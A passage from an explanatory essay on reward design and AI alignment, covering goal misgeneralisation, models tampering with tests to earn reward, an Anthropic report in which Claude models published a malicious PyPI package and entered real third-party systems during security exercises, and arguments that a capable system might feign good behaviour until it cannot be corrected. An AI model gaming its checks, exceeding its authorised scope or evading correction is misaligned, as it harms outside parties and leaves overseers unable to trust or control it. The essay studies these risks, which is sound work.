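In a later online discussion, a commenter asked what people would conclude if someone built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned well, broke no vases and let its owner shut it down. The commenter thought it natural to say that a substantial part of the 2019 problem had been solved, but expected many people to reply that this had never been the hard part.

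Shah replied more candidly that when he joined the field in 2017, he had thought of the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to maximise, a view he now considered clearly wrong. He had probably kept worrying about small errors in such functions until around mid-2019. He also warned against reading too much into texts written for machine-learning researchers, since a reviewer might reject a paper for mentioning the risks of very advanced AI.

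Paul Christiano, who led the early work on choosing between clips, took part in the same discussion. He had expected AI systems to predict people's approval long before they became dangerous, and had worried more about proposals too clever for people to evaluate and systems that only pretend to cooperate. So not all researchers held the view that Barnett criticised, and a robot that avoids breaking vases would change some researchers' views much more than others'.

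### Why a correct reward function might not be enough

Even if somebody writes a correct reward function, the trained robot may not care about its score. As Turner came to stress, rewards usually adjust a policy during training and need not become its goal. The robot may simply head for grey patches on the floor, and it may or may not also want what the reward function was meant to encourage.

People's goals can differ from what evolution selected for and from what their brains reward. Natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, and people who know this still use contraceptives. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning, gives the example of an addictive drug in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). The brain's reward system would strongly favour taking the drug, but many people refuse to try it because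 they don't want to become addicts. Some addicts take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding.

Byrnes explains this with a common design for learning machines. Besides the reward function, the machine has a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring. It chooses plans by this estimate, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings the estimate closer to the real reward in familiar situations, but they can differ in new ones. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

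The two-route robot could go wrong in this way even if its reward function correctly subtracts 3 points for a broken vase. Suppose that in every training home, the vase stands on the short route and the long route runs past the window. The robot would score 9.4 whether it learned to avoid vases or to take the route past the window. In a new home with the vase by the window, a robot that had learned to take the window route would break the vase and score 6.4, when the other route would have earned 9.6. The reward function ranks the two routes correctly, but the robot gets the lower score only after it has broken the vase.

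Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to get it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still handle the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was pursuing the wrong goal.

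Designers can reduce the problem by moving the coin or the vase around during training. But first they have to realise that the object's position matters, much as they have to remember that the vase exists. Byrnes adds that some mistakes leave no chance for correction. If an AI's value function wrongly favours a plan to copy the AI to computers outside its owner's control, a low reward afterwards may not bring it back under control.

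Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine could notice that its final goal was wrong and improve it. Petersen describes the obvious objection, which he traces to the philosopher David Hume. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary.

Petersen answers that people often begin with a vague aim, such as being happy, and work out what it involves by making their beliefs and wishes fit together. He thinks a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to do the same, and that this makes ethical behaviour more likely than Bostrom allows. But he grants that it is controversial whether coherence alone can make anyone ethical, since a tyrant might pursue the greatest possible suffering with perfect consistency. His argument also relies on further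 beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold. It gives the least reason to expect ethical behaviour from a machine with a simple goal, because such a goal has few details to work out.

### Tests as reward functions

Makers of home robots largely gave up formulas for a clean room, but developers of language models have returned to hand-written rewards. For example, a model writes a program and earns a reward if it passes a set of automated tests. Mathematics problems with known answers can work the same way. These rewards are easy to compute and don't depend on anybody's taste.

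Passing the tests is still a proxy for writing a good program. Byrnes cites an example from Google DeepMind in which a model can earn full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. A cleaning robot could cheat in the same way by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.

A model gains the most from tampering with the tests on hard tasks. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and detected tampering earns nothing. If the developers catch half of all attempts, tampering earns 0.5 points on average, which is more than honest work earns on any task the model would solve less than half the time. Subtracting a point for each detected attempt lowers the average for tampering to zero. But if the developers catch only one attempt in ten, tampering still averages 0.8 points with that penalty.

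The evaluation group METR measured this in OpenAI's o3 in 2025. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts, compared with under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. It could see the scoring code in the first set, which may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) warned that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance.

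A penalty can also teach the wrong lesson. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that punishing a system for cheating gives it the same training signal as punishing it for getting caught. He expects a system that learns mostly from such rewards to learn to avoid getting caught.

### When an AI agent damages what lies around its task

In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models broke into systems belonging to real third parties. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

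The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that somebody at the fictional company regularly tried to install a software package that didn't exist yet, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security firm's live database. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that deliberately test new packages.

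This incident resembles the vase example in some ways. The instructions left out everyone else's computers, as the reward function left out the vase, and the model harmed them while pursuing its narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

But the robot breaks the vase because nothing in its design represents the vase as valuable, whereas Mythos 5 could recognise the danger. Early in the exercise, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided that the site was probably fake. It repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model in the original run had clearly labelled only about 1% as real.

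Mythos 5's plan also depended on affecting other people's systems, while the cleaning robot has no use for the vase. The robot breaks it only to take a shorter path, and an empty floor would serve equally well. Mythos 5 needed other people's systems to accept its package, because the package was its way of reaching the flag. In that respect the case is closer to Russell's coffee robot, though the model had been told to carry out an attack and had only chosen the wrong victims.

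A missing instruction was part of the cause, but adding one worked less reliably than a penalty for breaking the vase. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
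| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder's effect seems to have weakened within a few turns because the model kept working. Telling the model directly that it had reached the public internet worked better. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Its reasoning described the company's website as real, but it assumed the website was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. A notice that outsiders had no permission to enter reduced the share of replays in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

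A third model, which Anthropic has not released, began searching for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it give up without a penalty, it gave up in every replay from that point. A cleaning robot might similarly do less damage if it could report that it had found no safe way past the vase.

These results bear on the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. The models could often judge a situation correctly and still act badly in it, which is the gap Yudkowsky described between understanding and caring. But they tended to stop when someone stated the relevant fact or rule plainly enough, and a machine with a fixed, hostile goal would have no reason to stop unless it was pretending.

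Anthropic could not find a single cause in the training. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

### Rewards from experience

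Language models get much of their ability from text that people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint, the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that the next generation of AI would learn mostly from its own experience. Its rewards would come from things it can measure in the world, such as costs, exam results, energy use or a person's health.

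Silver and Sutton proposed that a neural network choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal, instead of using one fixed reward for everything. For somebody who wants to get fitter, it might reward a mixture of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the mixture. Silver and Sutton hoped that a little of this feedback could guide a lot of learning, and correct the reward when it was wrong.

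Byrnes agrees that AI may develop in this direction, but thinks the plan for controlling it would fail. The measurements are proxies, and a capable system could raise them in ways the user would hate. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat. If the user's satisfaction were also measured, the system might raise that number by threatening the user's family.

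Silver and Sutton could answer that people would notice long before it came to that and change the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works now. When the boat-race agent kept circling to collect points, its designers could switch it off and rewrite the reward. He expects the method to fail once a system can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it would then behave well until nobody could correct it. Garfinkel expected smaller attempts at deception to give people a warning first, so he and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether developers would notice and understand such attempts.

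Byrnes also thinks that the good behaviour of today's language models is poor evidence about these future systems. A language model learns to imitate human writing, so it picks up much of people's ordinary decency. A system that learns from experience may watch someone queue for ice cream and learn that queuing leads to ice cream. But it has no reason to queue when pushing in would be quicker, unless its reward function gives it one.

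Byrnes is "all-but-certain" that such a system would only be pretending to be kind, unless somebody invents a better kind of reward. That seems too confident for a prediction about machines nobody has built. The evidence from Claude is mixed. Anthropic found examples of self-serving reasoning in Claude's reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and extra alignment training reduced them. But Claude began as a language model, so it isn't the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

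In his own research, Byrnes is looking for rewards that depend on what a machine is thinking as well as on what it visibly does. He believes that human social instincts work like this. People can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching, just by imagining how they would look to a friend, and most would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens for a free drink even if nobody could find out. Everitt and colleagues proposed a simple reward of this kind, which scores a robot's internal estimate of the dust. Both approaches require people to read a machine's internal state correctly. Byrnes says he does not yet know how to write the reward function he is looking for.
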